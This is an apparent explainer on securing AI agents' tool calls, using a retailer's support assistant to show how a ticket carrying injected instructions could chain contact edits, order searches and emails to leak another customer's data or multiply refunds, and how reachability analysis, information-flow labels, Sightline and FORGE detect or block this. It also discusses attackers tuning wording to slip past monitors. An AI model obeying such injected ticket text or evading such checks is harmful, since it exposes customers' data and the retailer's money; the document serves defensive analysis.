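Removing implausible edges can reduce the alarms, and so can including the authorization rules in the analysis. The edge from `read_ticket` to `send_email` matters much less if R2 stops the assistant from emailing an address taken from the ticket.

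### Computing reachable facts

Five tools give 5⁴ = 625 possible sequences of four calls and 5⁸ = 390,625 sequences of eight, not counting differences in arguments. Tracking which facts the calls can make true is easier than listing every sequence.

Suppose that the author of a ticket wants the order history of customer 77, who is someone else and belongs to the West region. Five facts are enough to describe what might happen:

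- `text`: The ticket's text is in the conversation.
- `data`: Customer 77's order history is in the conversation.
- `on_record`: The ticket author's email address is on customer 77's record.
- `refund`: The retailer has paid a refund that the ticket prompted.
- `leak`: The ticket author has received customer 77's order history.

Each tool can then be described in a line, with the facts it needs to the left of the arrow and the fact it adds to the right:

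```
read_ticket:                       -> text
search_orders:                     -> data
update_contact:  text              -> on_record
issue_refund:    text              -> refund
send_email:      data, on_record   -> leak
```

The lines for `update_contact` and `issue_refund` use the worst-case assumption that, once the ticket's text is in the conversation, the model might follow any instruction in it to make a call that the rules permit. R3 permits the contact change because Dana may edit West records, and R1 permits some refunds. The email needs `on_record` because R2 allows email only to the address on the customer's record.

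The computation starts with no facts. In each round, it applies every line whose conditions already hold, and it stops when a round adds nothing new.

| Round | New facts | Tools that add them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `text`, `data` | `read_ticket`, `search_orders` |
| 2 | `on_record`, `refund` | `update_contact`, `issue_refund` |
| 3 | `leak` | `send_email` |
| 4 | none | |

These four rounds cover sequences of every length. Working back from `leak` gives a chain in which the assistant reads the ticket, changes customer 77's address, searches for the customer's orders and emails the results to the new address.

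No call in the chain breaks any of the three rules. R1 doesn't apply because nobody requests a refund. R3 permits the change of address, and R2 permits the email because the recipient's address now matches the one on the record.

The weakness arises because R2 relies on the record for the customer's address, while R3 lets a clerk edit that record. A ticket that steers the clerk's assistant can therefore cause the same edit. Looking facts up in the retailer's records is safer than accepting them from the model only if the model can't edit those records. Saltzer and Schroeder raised this problem when they asked whether O'Hara could change the list that controls access to a file.

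### Adding a fourth rule

The retailer could add a rule:

- **R4.** Email may not go to an address that changed in the same session.

The computation has no way to test that something did *not* happen, so R4 has to become a positive condition. Let `old` mean that the ticket author's address was already on customer 77's record when the session began. The line for email becomes:

```
send_email:  data, on_record, old  -> leak
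```

No tool adds `old`, because no call can change how the session began. The first two rounds add the same four facts as before, and the third adds nothing. `leak` is no longer reachable, but the refund that the ticket prompted still is.

Under R4, a customer who writes in with a new email address can't receive a confirmation there until another session. The rule also blocks the path only within one session. The changed address stays on the record, so tomorrow's session would begin with both `on_record` and `old` true. If Dana then asked the assistant to send customer 77 an order summary, the summary would go to the ticket's author without any further injection. A stronger rule would block a new address until the customer confirmed it from the old one, which no tool can do for the customer.

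R4 needs a record of earlier calls, just as a limit on total refunds does. The computation also depends on a complete list of effects, because an unlisted effect could allow a leak through another chain of calls.

### Steps that need several facts

The email leaks customer 77's data only if the order history is in the conversation and the wrong address is on the record. An ordinary graph can't express this, because each edge means that one fact is enough to reach the next. In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) instead uses a *hypergraph*, in which a step can require several facts at once, like the line for `send_email`. Spera proves that a series of steps can reach a goal if and only if the round-by-round computation eventually adds it. Of 900 recorded multi-tool tasks from two public benchmarks, 42.6% included at least one step with such a joint requirement.

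Joint requirements also mean that two systems that are safe separately can be unsafe together. Suppose the retailer divides the work between two assistants as a precaution. One reads tickets and edits contact records, and the other searches orders and sends email. The first can reach `text` and `on_record`, and the second can reach `data`. Neither can reach `leak` alone, but together they can, even without exchanging messages, because they use the same customer records.

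Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied combined privileges for decades. A company could still easily approve each new assistant separately and never analyze them all together. The retailer should include every assistant that shares its records in the analysis, and repeat it when adding another.

The same method can identify which tools to remove. The leak needs `read_ticket`, `update_contact`, `search_orders` and `send_email`, and removing any one of them prevents it. Spera calls a set like this *minimal unsafe* and classifies the problem of recognizing one as coNP-complete, which would mean that no fast general method is known. This classification seems mistaken, because the paper's own definition can be checked by running the computation once on the whole set and once with each member removed, and each run is fast. Listing all the minimal unsafe sets is harder, because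 there can be a huge number of them.

### Budgets, exclusions and revocation

The computation is fast because the program adds each fact only once. For every line, it keeps a count of the conditions still missing. It lowers the count when one becomes true and applies the line when the count reaches zero. The total work grows in proportion to n + mk, where n is the number of facts, m is the number of lines and k is the largest number of conditions in any line.

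Database researchers have long used this kind of reasoning in Datalog, a language of if-then rules. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026) proves that the hypergraph method is equivalent to Datalog without variables. An analyst can therefore use established Datalog techniques to update the results after a change without starting again, and to show which starting facts led to a leak.

All of this assumes that calls only add facts. In that case, a call that is possible now will still be possible after any other call, so the order doesn't matter, and the computation can treat every possible call as having already happened. Real policies often break this assumption. The policy language for agents in *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) includes budgets, exclusions and revocation, each of which makes the order or number of calls matter.

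A budget limits how often the assistant may do something. If Dana's assistant could make only three calls in a session, it could never complete the four-call chain. The computation would report the leak anyway, because it doesn't count calls. Petri nets, an older kind of model in which steps use up tokens, can represent budgets, but analyzing them generally requires searching through possible states.

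An exclusion prevents the assistant from using two permissions in the same session. If the retailer excluded using `update_contact` with `send_email`, the assistant could use either but not both. The simple computation would still add the results of both to one collection of facts, even though no session could produce both.

Revoking a permission during a session blocks later calls that need it, but it doesn't remove information that earlier calls returned. If the retailer revokes access to `search_orders` after a search, the results are still in the conversation, so `data` has to remain true.

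An exact analysis has to track which facts can be true at the same time. Five facts have 32 possible combinations, and 30 facts have more than a billion. Programs can often avoid examining every combination, but in the worst case an exact analysis is much slower than the simple computation.

The retailer can often ignore budgets, exclusions and revocations if it accepts some false alarms. If every line requires only that certain facts be true, removing these limits can only add to what is reachable. So when the simple computation finds no leak, the real system has none either, provided that the list of effects is complete. This reasoning fails when a rule requires something to be absent. Suppose a refund is allowed only if the order has no earlier refund on record. A call that deleted the record would make a second refund possible, and an analysis that ignored deletions would miss it.

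### The 1976 safety question

For permissions in general, no algorithm can always determine what is reachable. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) describes permissions as a table, called the access matrix, with a row for each user or program and a column for each object. Each cell lists the rights that the user or program has over the object, such as "read" or "own". Commands can check whether certain rights are present and then add or delete rights, rows or columns. For example, a command might let a file's owner give someone else the right to read it.

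Their *safety question* is whether any series of commands, starting from a given table, can put a particular right into a cell that didn't contain it before. They proved that this question is undecidable, so no program can answer it correctly for every system of this kind. In the proof, the table serves as a general-purpose computer's memory, and the commands carry out the computer's program. They add the right to a cell only when that program finishes. A method that always answered the safety question could therefore determine whether any given program ever finishes, and Alan Turing had shown that no method can do this.

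The contact chain fits this description. R2 effectively lets Dana email whatever address is on a customer's record, so changing the address with `update_contact` can let Dana email a new one.

Particular systems can still be analyzed despite this result. Harrison and colleagues emphasized this and described a restricted class of systems for which the question is decidable. In these *mono-operational* systems, each command makes only one change to the table. They admitted that such systems are "not terribly realistic". Even creating a file and making its creator the owner takes two changes.

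Deciding whether a mono-operational system is unsafe is NP-complete, so a proposed leak is easy to verify but finding one may take impractically long. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li report an error in the original proof and correct it, leaving the conclusion unchanged. The proof assumed that deletions can be ignored because commands check only for rights that are present. But under the 1976 definition, a right leaks when a command enters it into a cell that lacked it just before, so deleting a right and restoring it counts as a leak. Tripunitara and Li also argue for defining a leak by comparing the table with its starting state, which is closer to what most people would mean by the word.

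Other models make security decidable by restricting how rights can spread. The textbook chapter *Chapter 3. Foundational Results* describes the take-grant model, which Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented in the same year. Its fixed rules govern how rights can be taken from others, granted to them or removed, and how new objects are created. The security of such a system can be decided in time proportional to its size. *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model* (2025) obtains its main result for a more modern access-control model by making an assumption similar to the mono-operational one.

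The support assistant's possible chains of tool calls can be worked out because it has a fixed set of tools and the analysis uses a fixed list of facts. This would no longer be true if the assistant could write and run its own programs. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove that no algorithm can predict whether a model connected to a general-purpose computer will run a program equivalent to some dangerous one. Limiting the model's context and running time makes the question decidable, but it is still PSPACE-complete, so answering it can take impractically long even when it needs only modest memory.

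They conclude that guardrails and lists of permitted actions can provide only imperfect safety. That is right for predicting everything an agent might do, but a check at the order system evaluates each refund request as it arrives, so it doesn't depend on such predictions.

### Graphs built from real tools

Two projects from Sun Yat-sen University test how well tool-call graphs work in practice. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRaft*, look for data that an agent sends unnecessarily. For instance, a user might ask an agent to email a payment date to an auditor, and the agent might include the credit card number. They define the over-exposed data as:

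(sent − (needed ∪ intended)) ∩ retrieved

This is everything the agent retrieved from the source and sent to the sink, except what the user meant to send and what the task required.

AgentRaft first connects two tools if their data types are compatible. A language model then judges from the tools' descriptions whether one tool's output would make sense as the other's input. The program finds every path that runs from a source to a sink without repeating a tool. For each path, it writes prompts meant to make the agent follow it and records what data reaches the sink. Three language models vote on whether each piece of data was necessary.

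*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) looks for input that reaches a dangerous function, such as one that runs commands or queries a database. It identifies the tools whose inputs can reach these functions, then works backward to find what could supply those inputs. It connects two tools directly when one returns something the other accepts, and indirectly when one stores data the other can read later. A language model then discards chains that don't form a sensible workflow. ChainFuzzer runs the remaining chains with test inputs to see whether those inputs take effect.

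| | AgentRaft | ChainFuzzer |
|---|---|---|
| Agents tested | 4, built by the researchers | 20 open-source applications |
| Tools or functions | 121 | 998 |
| Candidate chains | 608 | 2,388 |
| Confirmed problems | 347 chains with over-exposure | 365 distinct flaws |
| False edges | 11 of 312 reported | 26 of 740 checked |
| Missed edges | 20 of 321 real ones | not measured |

AgentRaft found over-exposure in 57% of its chains, but this figure doesn't measure how often it happens in everyday use. The program tried five prompts on each chain and counted the chain if any of them exposed unnecessary data. The share of individual prompts that did so was 38%. The tests covered only four typical agents, which the researchers designed using 6,675 tools collected from an online directory.

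AgentRaft's voting models were fairly accurate. In a manual check of 400 prompts with over-exposure, they correctly identified 618 over-exposed pieces of data, wrongly flagged 16 and missed 11. The claim that AgentRaft finds about 99% of the risky chains with only 150 prompts is less convincing. It is based on one of the four agents and a reference list of 94 chains, exactly the number AgentRaft had found for that agent. The comparison shows that AgentRaft finds these chains quickly, but not whether there were others.

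ChainFuzzer gives better evidence that chains matter in real software. It found flaws in 19 of the 20 applications, and 302 of the 365 flaws required more than one tool. When the researchers turned off its search for chains, it found only 63 flaws, so an audit that tested each tool separately would have missed most of them.

Small error rates for individual edges add up over a chain. In the sample that Wu and colleagues checked, 3.5% of the edges were false, but 17 of the 200 chains (8.5%) contained at least one false edge. AgentRaft missed about 6% of the real edges in its graphs, so if its misses were independent, it would lose more than one in six chains with three edges.

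Missing an edge is worse than including a false one, because a missed edge can hide an attack, while a false one only takes up some of the retailer's time. Lin and colleagues describe their graph as an over-approximation, meaning that it should include every meaningful connection, but the 20 missed edges show that it doesn't. Filtering with a language model creates a risk in ChainFuzzer, because it removes chains that no user would sensibly want but an attacker might. These graphs are therefore good for finding problems to fix, but an empty result doesn't prove that no dangerous chain exists.

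Both programs would probably miss the contact chain. AgentRaft connects tools through returned values, and `update_contact` presumably returns little more than a confirmation. ChainFuzzer covers stored data, but its list of dangerous functions isn't designed to catch an ordinary email with the wrong recipient. In any case, the model can copy the address straight from the ticket into `send_email`. The contact change matters only because R2 then permits the email, so an analysis can't find the connection unless it includes the retailer's rules.

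### Checking combinations in a policy

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao analyze the policy before anyone uses it. In their system, an agent must obtain a capability, a short-lived permission, for each kind of operation. The policy lists the capabilities each operation requires and the combinations an agent may not hold in one session. From these lists, a static analyzer works out which pairs of capabilities an agent can hold together, and whether any of those pairs combines access to sensitive data with a way to send it out.

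Their customer-service policy has eight capabilities, which make 28 pairs. The analyzer found that the policy prohibits six of these pairs and that no permitted combination would let an agent both read sensitive data and communicate externally. A banking policy with 11 capabilities prohibits nine of its 55 pairs, and the analyzer found no path for sending out sensitive data there either.

Reachability analysis also found that no agent could use `delete_customer` under the customer-service policy, because the rules for prerequisites and exclusions contradicted each other. Such a conflict arises when an operation requires a capability that the policy forbids the agent to hold alongside it. Each rule may look reasonable to a reviewer, and a security test would show only that the system correctly refuses the call. Reachability analysis can find legitimate operations that have become impossible,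 as well as dangerous ones that remain possible. Policy authors can list the workflows an agent needs, and the analyzer checks whether the agent can obtain all the necessary capabilities together. After the researchers corrected a similar conflict in the banking policy, all six of its workflows were feasible.

For the support assistant, this kind of analysis would flag the combination of `search_orders` and `send_email`. Prohibiting the pair would stop the leak, but the assistant could no longer look up a customer's order and email the customer about it. If the retailer had listed that workflow, the analyzer would report the conflict before Dana ran into it. Prohibiting `update_contact` with `send_email` would keep the workflow and still break the chain within a session. However, this prohibition is stricter than R4, because correcting one customer's phone number would prevent the assistant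 from emailing any customer for the rest of the session.

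## Whether an input to the model influenced its call

The retailer could stop only the calls that a ticket had influenced, which would block less useful work than banning `update_contact` together with `send_email`. The tool-call graph can't identify those calls, because it treats any result as possibly affecting any later call. The retailer would have to find out whether a given ticket affected a given call.

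### Where data-flow analysis stops

For ordinary code, an analysis tool can determine from the source which inputs can affect a function's output. Suppose a function takes an order, a region and a comment, and returns the tax due. If no line that computes the tax uses the comment, the comment can't affect the result. The tool lists the inputs that can affect the output in a *data-flow summary*, and applies the summary wherever the program calls the function.

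A call to a language model has no code to summarize. The program only sends a prompt and receives a response, which the model computes from the prompt by arithmetic on billions of learned numbers. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, describe this as a boundary between natural language and programming language. They note that analysis tools such as CodeQL and Semgrep treat the model's response as opaque and so lose track of any data that flows through it.

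A ticket could persuade the assistant to call `issue_refund(1001, 180)` without any of the ticket's words appearing in the arguments, so searching the call for those words isn't enough. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, distinguish content that a model carries into a call, perhaps reworded, from text that only affects which call the model makes. To detect the second kind of influence, their tool replaces the suspect text with neutral text and tests whether the call would still occur. The tool works from logs after the call, so it can help investigate a refund but can't stop one.

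### Two extreme assumptions

Without a summary, an analysis can assume either that the model's output is unrelated to every input or that it derives from all of them. Suppose the prompt contains Dana's message, a ticket and the record of order 1001, which lists a total of $180. The retailer requires a supervisor to approve any refund that a ticket influenced.

In one session, Dana asks for a full refund and the model takes the amount, $180, from the order record. In another, Dana asks for only the $10 delivery charge back, but the ticket contains a claim that the store promised a full refund, and the model refunds $180. Both sessions produce the same call, and R1 allows it.

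| Assumption about the output | Dana asked for the full refund | The ticket caused the full refund |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to every input | pays, correctly | pays, wrongly |
| Derived from every input | waits for approval, needlessly | waits for approval, correctly |

The second assumption also causes a problem with the order record. If the retailer labels order records confidential, even an email saying "We have received your message" would get that label, because the record was in the prompt. A rule against emailing confidential data would then block the email.

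Security researchers usually accept these false alarms. In information-flow control, software attaches labels such as "untrusted" or "confidential" to data and carries them along as the data moves. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give a model's response the labels of all the messages and tool descriptions the model received. They call this sound but possibly too conservative. *SPA* (2026) describes a system that also combines the labels of all inputs, so that an attacker can't make text look trustworthy by passing it through a model.

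The labels then spread, because the response becomes part of the next prompt, so the next output gets the same labels and any new ones. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns that every piece of data may eventually have every label, which makes the labels useless. Researchers call this label creep or label explosion. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, found that a system's size and how developers divide tools among its agents strongly affect the spread. Better design reduced the resulting loss of utility but couldn't eliminate it, so they conclude that systems also need ways to remove labels. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, had earlier proposed keeping only the labels of inputs that influenced the output, which requires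 a system to identify those inputs.

### A taxonomy with 25 labels

Xu and colleagues work from outside the model, comparing its input with its output. Programs usually build prompts by filling slots in a template, called placeholders, with values such as a ticket's text. The researchers sort what can happen to a placeholder's content into 25 labels, based on how much of it survives, on a five-level scale, and whether the output is prose, structured data or something executable.

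| What survives of the input | Some of the labels | Example at the support desk |
|---|---|---|
| Exact words | Fragment Copy, Keyword Echo | An email quotes the ticket |
| Meaning | Paraphrase Rewrite, Translation | An email restates the complaint |
| Main points | General Summarization | Dana gets a summary of a long ticket |
| A single signal | Binary Decision, Computed Number | The ticket determines whether to refund |
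| Little or nothing | Ignored, Policy Refusal | The refund would be the same without the ticket |

A placeholder can have several labels, and about three-quarters of those in the study did. Four labels mean that its content doesn't appear in the output: Ignored, Missing Context, Missing Capabilities and Policy Refusal. If p is a placeholder and L(p) its set of labels, the rule is:

reach(p) ⇔ L(p) ⊄ {Ignored, Missing Context, Missing Capabilities, Policy Refusal}

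In other words, a placeholder reaches the output if it has at least one label outside this set. When Dana asks for the full refund, the ticket might have only the label Ignored, while the order record has Fragment Copy because the model copied its total. The call would then keep the record's security label and lose the ticket's. A placeholder labeled Unclassifiable counts as reaching the output, which is the cautious choice. If the raters wrongly mark an influential ticket as Ignored, the analysis misses the flow.

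The raters, three language models from different companies, labeled 8,119 pairs of placeholders and outputs from open-source Python programs, discussed their disagreements, and kept each label that at least two of them supported. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.77, where 1 is perfect, and 0.72 on a sample of 200 pairs that two of the researchers also labeled. Just 7% of the pairs had only non-reaching labels.

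Xu and colleagues tested the taxonomy on security problems using 353 pairs of a placeholder and a dangerous function, such as one that runs commands. In 110 pairs, human reviewers judged that an attacker who controlled the placeholder could affect what reached the function. Assuming that everything propagates finds all 110, but only 31% of the warnings are right. The best version of the new method combined the taxonomy with a language model that traced the remaining path through the code. It found 94% of the 110, and 73% of its warnings were right. Its F1 score, which combines these two rates, was 81.7%, compared with 47.5% for assuming that everything propagates and 50% to 63% for language models that judged the whole path in one step.

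The comparison overstates how much the taxonomy helps. The simple baseline also assumes that every output reaches every dangerous function, so tracing the code should remove many false warnings by itself. Because so few placeholders had only non-reaching labels, tracing probably accounts for most of the improvement. The error analysis lists 17 missed flows, but the reported rates imply no more than 13 for any version.

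The labels also don't match the security question, because the raters labeled what the model did with one recorded value, while the reviewers considered any value an attacker might choose. A model that ignores a harmless ticket may still obey a malicious one in the same slot. The reviewers judged four of 30 combinations labeled Ignored to be dangerous.

### Why attention limits influence

*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a November project with two of the same researchers, instead uses the model's attention to estimate *reach*, one recorded call at a time. It keeps the earlier definition: a placeholder reaches the output if the output visibly reflects its content. The output may copy or transform that content, or the content may determine a decision, a selection, a computed value, the format or a quantity such as length.

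Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens and keeps a list of numbers for each position. In every layer, components called *attention heads* update the numbers at one position with a weighted mix of the numbers at that position and earlier positions. Everything else in the layer works on each position separately, so information can get from the ticket to the call only through attention.

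For one head, Xu and colleagues prove this bound:

‖∂oₜ/∂hₛ‖ ≤ aₜₛ · cₜₛ

Here hₛ is the list of numbers the head receives from an earlier position s, and oₜ is what the head adds at a later position t. The left side measures how strongly a tiny change at s can affect the head's output at t. On the right, aₜₛ is the attention weight that t gives to s, and cₜₛ is a factor that depends on the model and the text. If the weight is zero, a tiny change at s has no effect on that output. The researchers extended the bound through all the layers, including indirect routes through other positions, and checked the proof by computer. If no chain of attention leads from the ticket to the call, the ticket has no *first-order* influence, meaning that tiny changes to it don't affect the call.

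However, attention weights are almost never exactly zero, and a very small weight doesn't prove that an input had no influence. The bound covers tiny changes, but substituting a different ticket may be a large change and may greatly increase the weight. Xu and colleagues construct a head whose weight on a placeholder is 1/(1 + e^(−20u)), where u represents the content. As u goes from −1 to 1, the weight rises from about two billionths to nearly one, and the output changes. A head might similarly respond only to tickets that mention damage. It would give almost no attention to a ticket that doesn't mention any, even though the omission may be why the model refuses a refund.

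The researchers' data for one of their models contained no true flow with so little attention. A large attention weight doesn't prove influence either, because a head can attend to text without passing anything on, or another head can cancel its effect.

Changing an input to see whether the model's output changes can miss that input's influence. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) measures how far small changes to a passage move the model's probabilities for its next token. In one of its examples, a job applicant's CV contains hidden instructions to recommend the applicant, and these influence the recommendation about three times as much as the employer's criteria. But when a model is nearly certain of its answer, small changes hardly move the probabilities, even if the passage determined the answer. Deleting a passage can also miss its influence when the same information appears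 elsewhere. If Dana's message and the ticket both contain the amount, deleting either one may not change the call.

### How Sightline decides

Sightline runs the model once over the recorded prompt and output. It measures how much attention each head gives each placeholder while the model produces the output. A simple statistical model, trained on labeled examples, turns these measurements into a score for each placeholder. Sightline removes a placeholder from the summary if its score is below a threshold.

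The researchers set the threshold by *calibration*, using labeled calls from many repository families (a family is a software project and its copies). They randomly choose one true flow from each family and sort these flows by score. With 1,000 families and a target miss rate of 1%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. If a new flow comes from the same kind of data, it is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so the chance that it scores below the threshold is at most 10 in 1,001. This limit holds however good or bad the scores are, but better scores let Sightline remove more false flows at the same miss rate.

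The main test used four open models (Qwen3-8B, Granite 4.2 3B, Gemma 4 E2B and Nemotron 3 Nano 4B) and calls from 2,103 repository families held out of training. Between 12% and 14% of placeholders didn't reach the output. At a target miss rate of 1%, Sightline missed about 1% of true flows and removed between 43.9% (Nemotron) and 65.6% (Qwen) of spurious flows. The best competing method on each model removed between 22% and 38%.

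When 130 of 1,000 placeholders don't reach the output, assuming that all of them do produces 130 false flows. Sightline would remove roughly 57 to 85 of these but miss about nine real flows. The total number of labels would fall by less than a tenth, because most inputs do affect the output. The reduction could be larger for an agent that collects many irrelevant results over a long session.

Three language models generated the reference labels and another generated plausible placeholder values, so the measured accuracy depends partly on the quality of those labels and values. As a check, the researchers planted unique names and numbers in prompts. Sightline reported all 476 cases in which these appeared word for word in the output, although copied words are the easiest kind of influence to detect.

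Sightline takes 0.2 seconds or less per call, fast enough to run before a refund. Having one language model apply the taxonomy's definition of reach takes about 13 seconds per placeholder. If the retailer's model is closed, Sightline can run an open model over the same text and use that model's attention. This worked about as well when the researchers treated each of their four models as closed. However, all four were small models with reasoning mode turned off, so the result may not carry over to the larger models that most companies use as agents.

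### When an attacker chooses the input

A 1% miss rate is an average over calls that resemble the calibration data, and a malicious ticket isn't a random draw from that data. Sightline could miss almost nothing in ordinary tickets and everything in tickets with some unusual wording, and still miss only 1% overall. An attacker who found that wording could use it to avoid detection every time.

Xu and colleagues state that the guarantee holds on average and assumes that new cases are *exchangeable* with the calibration data, which roughly means they come from the same source. To test Sightline when this assumption is weaker, they calibrated it on one collection of repositories and evaluated it on another. It still missed about 1% of true flows and removed 43.8% to 60.1% of the spurious ones. This is good evidence that Sightline works on unfamiliar programs, but nobody had written those programs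 to fool it. Their discussion of limitations doesn't consider an attacker who adapts to the tool.

Sightline was tested on AgentDojo, a set of prompt injection attacks against agents. With a target miss rate of 5%, it removed half of the unnecessary labels from a Qwen agent's calls. All 34 calls that carried out an attack kept an untrusted label, so a policy that blocked calls with untrusted labels would have stopped them. But the attacks weren't designed to evade Sightline, and the calibration data came from the same benchmark. Even if the 34 calls were independent, the result would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 8%.

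The retailer could reasonably use Sightline to decide which refunds a supervisor should review first. Letting Sightline remove the ticket's label would be risky when that label is the only thing preventing a payment. A safer option, which Costa and colleagues attribute to Siddiqui and colleagues, is to identify the influential messages and regenerate the response from those alone. If the system leaves out the ticket and the model still produces the $180 refund, the ticket's text can't have shaped the new call. This takes an extra model call, and it doesn't help when the model needs the ticket to do its job.

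### Influence and control

A ticket often should influence a refund, as when a customer reports a broken kettle and the assistant refunds the money because of that report. Štorek and colleagues also point out that untrusted content may be ordinary data for the task, so its influence doesn't show that a call is harmful.

*Attacker Control and Bug Prioritization* (Lacombe and Bardin, 2025) examines how much control such influence gives an attacker in conventional software. It defines a variable's *domain of control* as the set of values that an attacker can give it by choosing the program's inputs. The attacker has weak control if the set contains at least two values, and strong control if it contains every value the variable could hold. Tracking labels can't establish even weak control, because a labeled variable may still have only one possible value. If the tracking is complete, a missing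 label means that the attacker can't change the value.

The retailer's rules reduce what a ticket can control, even when they don't remove its influence.

| What a ticket might affect | Without the rules | With R1 and R2 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of one refund | any amount | $1 to $500 |
| Order to refund | any order | West orders from the last 90 days |
| Recipient of an email to customer 77 | any address | the address on customer 77's record |

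With R2 in place, the ticket may influence the wording of an email to customer 77, but the recipient has only one possible value. The ticket can influence the recipient too if it first causes the assistant to edit the record, as in the contact chain.

The danger depends on which values an attacker can select, not how many. Lacombe and Bardin compare two bugs that let an attacker write too much data into memory. Each allows 40 possible sizes, but one always crashes the program, while the other can let the attacker take it over. At the support desk, a ticket that can affect which of 500 greetings the model uses is harmless, but one that can affect whether the model uses the customer's address or the attacker's is dangerous.

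Štorek and colleagues describe an attack that gave the attacker only partial control over an agent's call. An injected instruction told the agent to send the contents of a private email to an address the attacker had chosen. The agent sent details of a calendar event to that address instead. The benchmark counted the attack as a failure, although the attacker had chosen the recipient. A single judgment about the whole call would hide this difference between the recipient and the text.

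Lacombe and Bardin calculate the domain of control from the conditions in a program's code, which isn't possible for a model. The retailer could try many tickets and record the resulting calls, but an untried ticket might still produce a value that the tests missed.

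## Rules that depend on earlier calls and on where arguments came from

R1 limits how a ticket can affect a single refund, but not how many refunds the assistant can issue. Suppose the assistant requests three $400 refunds on order 1002, the $620 West order from ten days ago. Each refund is under $500, in Dana's region and within 90 days, so the engine allows all three, and the retailer pays back $1,200 on a $620 order.

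Emails have a similar problem. Customer 52 sends a ticket with a hidden instruction to include customer 77's order history in the reply. The assistant reads the ticket, searches for customer 77's orders and emails them to customer 52. Dana is allowed to read tickets and search orders. If the gateway uses the open ticket to work out which customer an email concerns, R2 permits the email too, because it goes to the address on customer 52's record. This leak doesn't require changing any record, unlike the contact chain.

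A policy engine that receives one call at a time can't stop either of these. Other software has to record the earlier calls and identify for the engine which of them might have affected the current one.

### The event graph in FORGE

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a monitor that keeps such a record and checks each call against it. Earlier versions of the paper presented it as a policy compiler called PCAS. FORGE attaches small pieces of code wherever an agent's program calls the model, runs a tool or sends a web request. This code adds each message, tool call and result to an *event graph*, with an edge from each event to any later event that may depend on it.

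FORGE doesn't estimate which inputs mattered to the model. A model's response gets an edge from every message in the history that the model received. For the leak to customer 52, the graph looks like this:

| Event | What happens | Depends directly on |
|---|---|---|
| e1 | Dana asks for a reply to the ticket | |
| e2 | The model calls `read_ticket` | e1 |
| e3 | The tool returns the ticket's text | e2 |
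| e4 | The model calls `search_orders` for customer 77 | e1 to e3 |
| e5 | The tool returns customer 77's orders | e4 |
| e6 | The model calls `send_email` to customer 52 | e1 to e5 |

When several agents work at once, an event in one agent doesn't depend on an earlier event in another unless a message or result connects them. A plain log sorted by time wouldn't show which events are connected.

Before a privileged call runs, FORGE turns the graph into Datalog facts, such as "e6 depends on e3". It adds facts about the call, the caller's verified identity and the application's own data. The policy is a set of Datalog rules. The retailer could write these:

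```
tainted(E)     :- ticket_text(E).
tainted(E)     :- depends_on(E, F), tainted(F).
others_data(E) :- other_customer_record(E).
others_data(E) :- depends_on(E, F), others_data(F).
deny(A)        :- email(A), tainted(A), others_data(A).
```

The left side of each rule holds when everything on the right does. The first rule marks e3, the ticket's text, as tainted. The second is recursive and marks anything that depends on a tainted event, so the mark spreads to e4, e5 and e6. The next two rules spread a second mark in the same way, starting from e5, for records of customers other than the one whose ticket is open. The email, e6, has both marks, so the last rule derives `deny(e6)`. Recursion lets the marks follow a chain of any length, for example when one agent summarizes the ticket and passes the summary to another.

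As in Cedar, `deny` overrides `allow`. If the rules derive neither, FORGE applies the default the retailer chose. A blocked agent receives an explanation and may try something else.

Palumbo and colleagues use a broader rule in their example, which blocks any external email that depends on both untrusted text and sensitive data. At a support desk, that would stop every reply that mentions the customer's own order. The retailer's narrower rule can also block too much. If Dana asked for a list of yesterday's refunds earlier in the session, the list would stay in the conversation, and the rule would stop the assistant from answering any ticket by email afterwards.

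### The two conditions

FORGE guarantees that a call never runs if the policy derives a denial for it. This guarantee depends on complete mediation and on what Palumbo and colleagues call *faithful observation*, which means the facts given to the policy correctly describe the events, their dependencies and the identities involved.

A tool breaks the first condition if it opens its own network connection without using a monitored library. The second can fail when a function starts several tasks at once and one of them sends a message before FORGE has recorded it. FORGE delays each decision until the policy engine has received all the recorded events that the call depends on, but it can't wait for unrecorded ones. A mislabeled fact can also cause a wrong decision. If the order system failed to mark e5 as another customer's record, the policy would allow the leak.

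The same graph can enforce rules about what must happen first. In one test, agents answered questions about drug side effects and had to get a supervisor's approval before querying a US government database. The approval had to be in the agent's own current session, so one agent couldn't use another's. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorized requests in 15 runs. With it, FORGE blocked 40 requests, and the agents asked for approval each time and still gave the correct answer in all 15 runs.

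### Checking the source of each argument

A rule about the whole conversation can also block calls that the untrusted text did not influence, such as a refund on an order that Dana named. Palumbo and colleagues therefore wrote a second kind of policy, which checks where individual arguments came from.

Under this *provenance policy*, an agent that has read untrusted text can send something only to destinations that appear in the user's request, the operator's records or another trusted source. The policy denies the call if the destination field is empty, because otherwise the call would pass with no destination to check. For operations such as deletions, the user must also have asked for that kind of effect, and the affected item must usually come from the user or the operator's records.

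Users often describe an item without naming it, as in "delete the largest file". The agent then takes the file's identifier from a list that a tool returned. Every identifier on that list has the same source, so checking provenance can't establish whether the agent chose the right file. FORGE instead works out which file is largest and compares it with the agent's choice. A further rule denies the deletion if any list in the conversation has a different largest file. Without this rule, the agent could delete the largest file, list the files again, and delete the next one because it is the largest on the new list.

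Because the assistant can edit contact records, the retailer would have to count only addresses that were there before the session, as R4 does.

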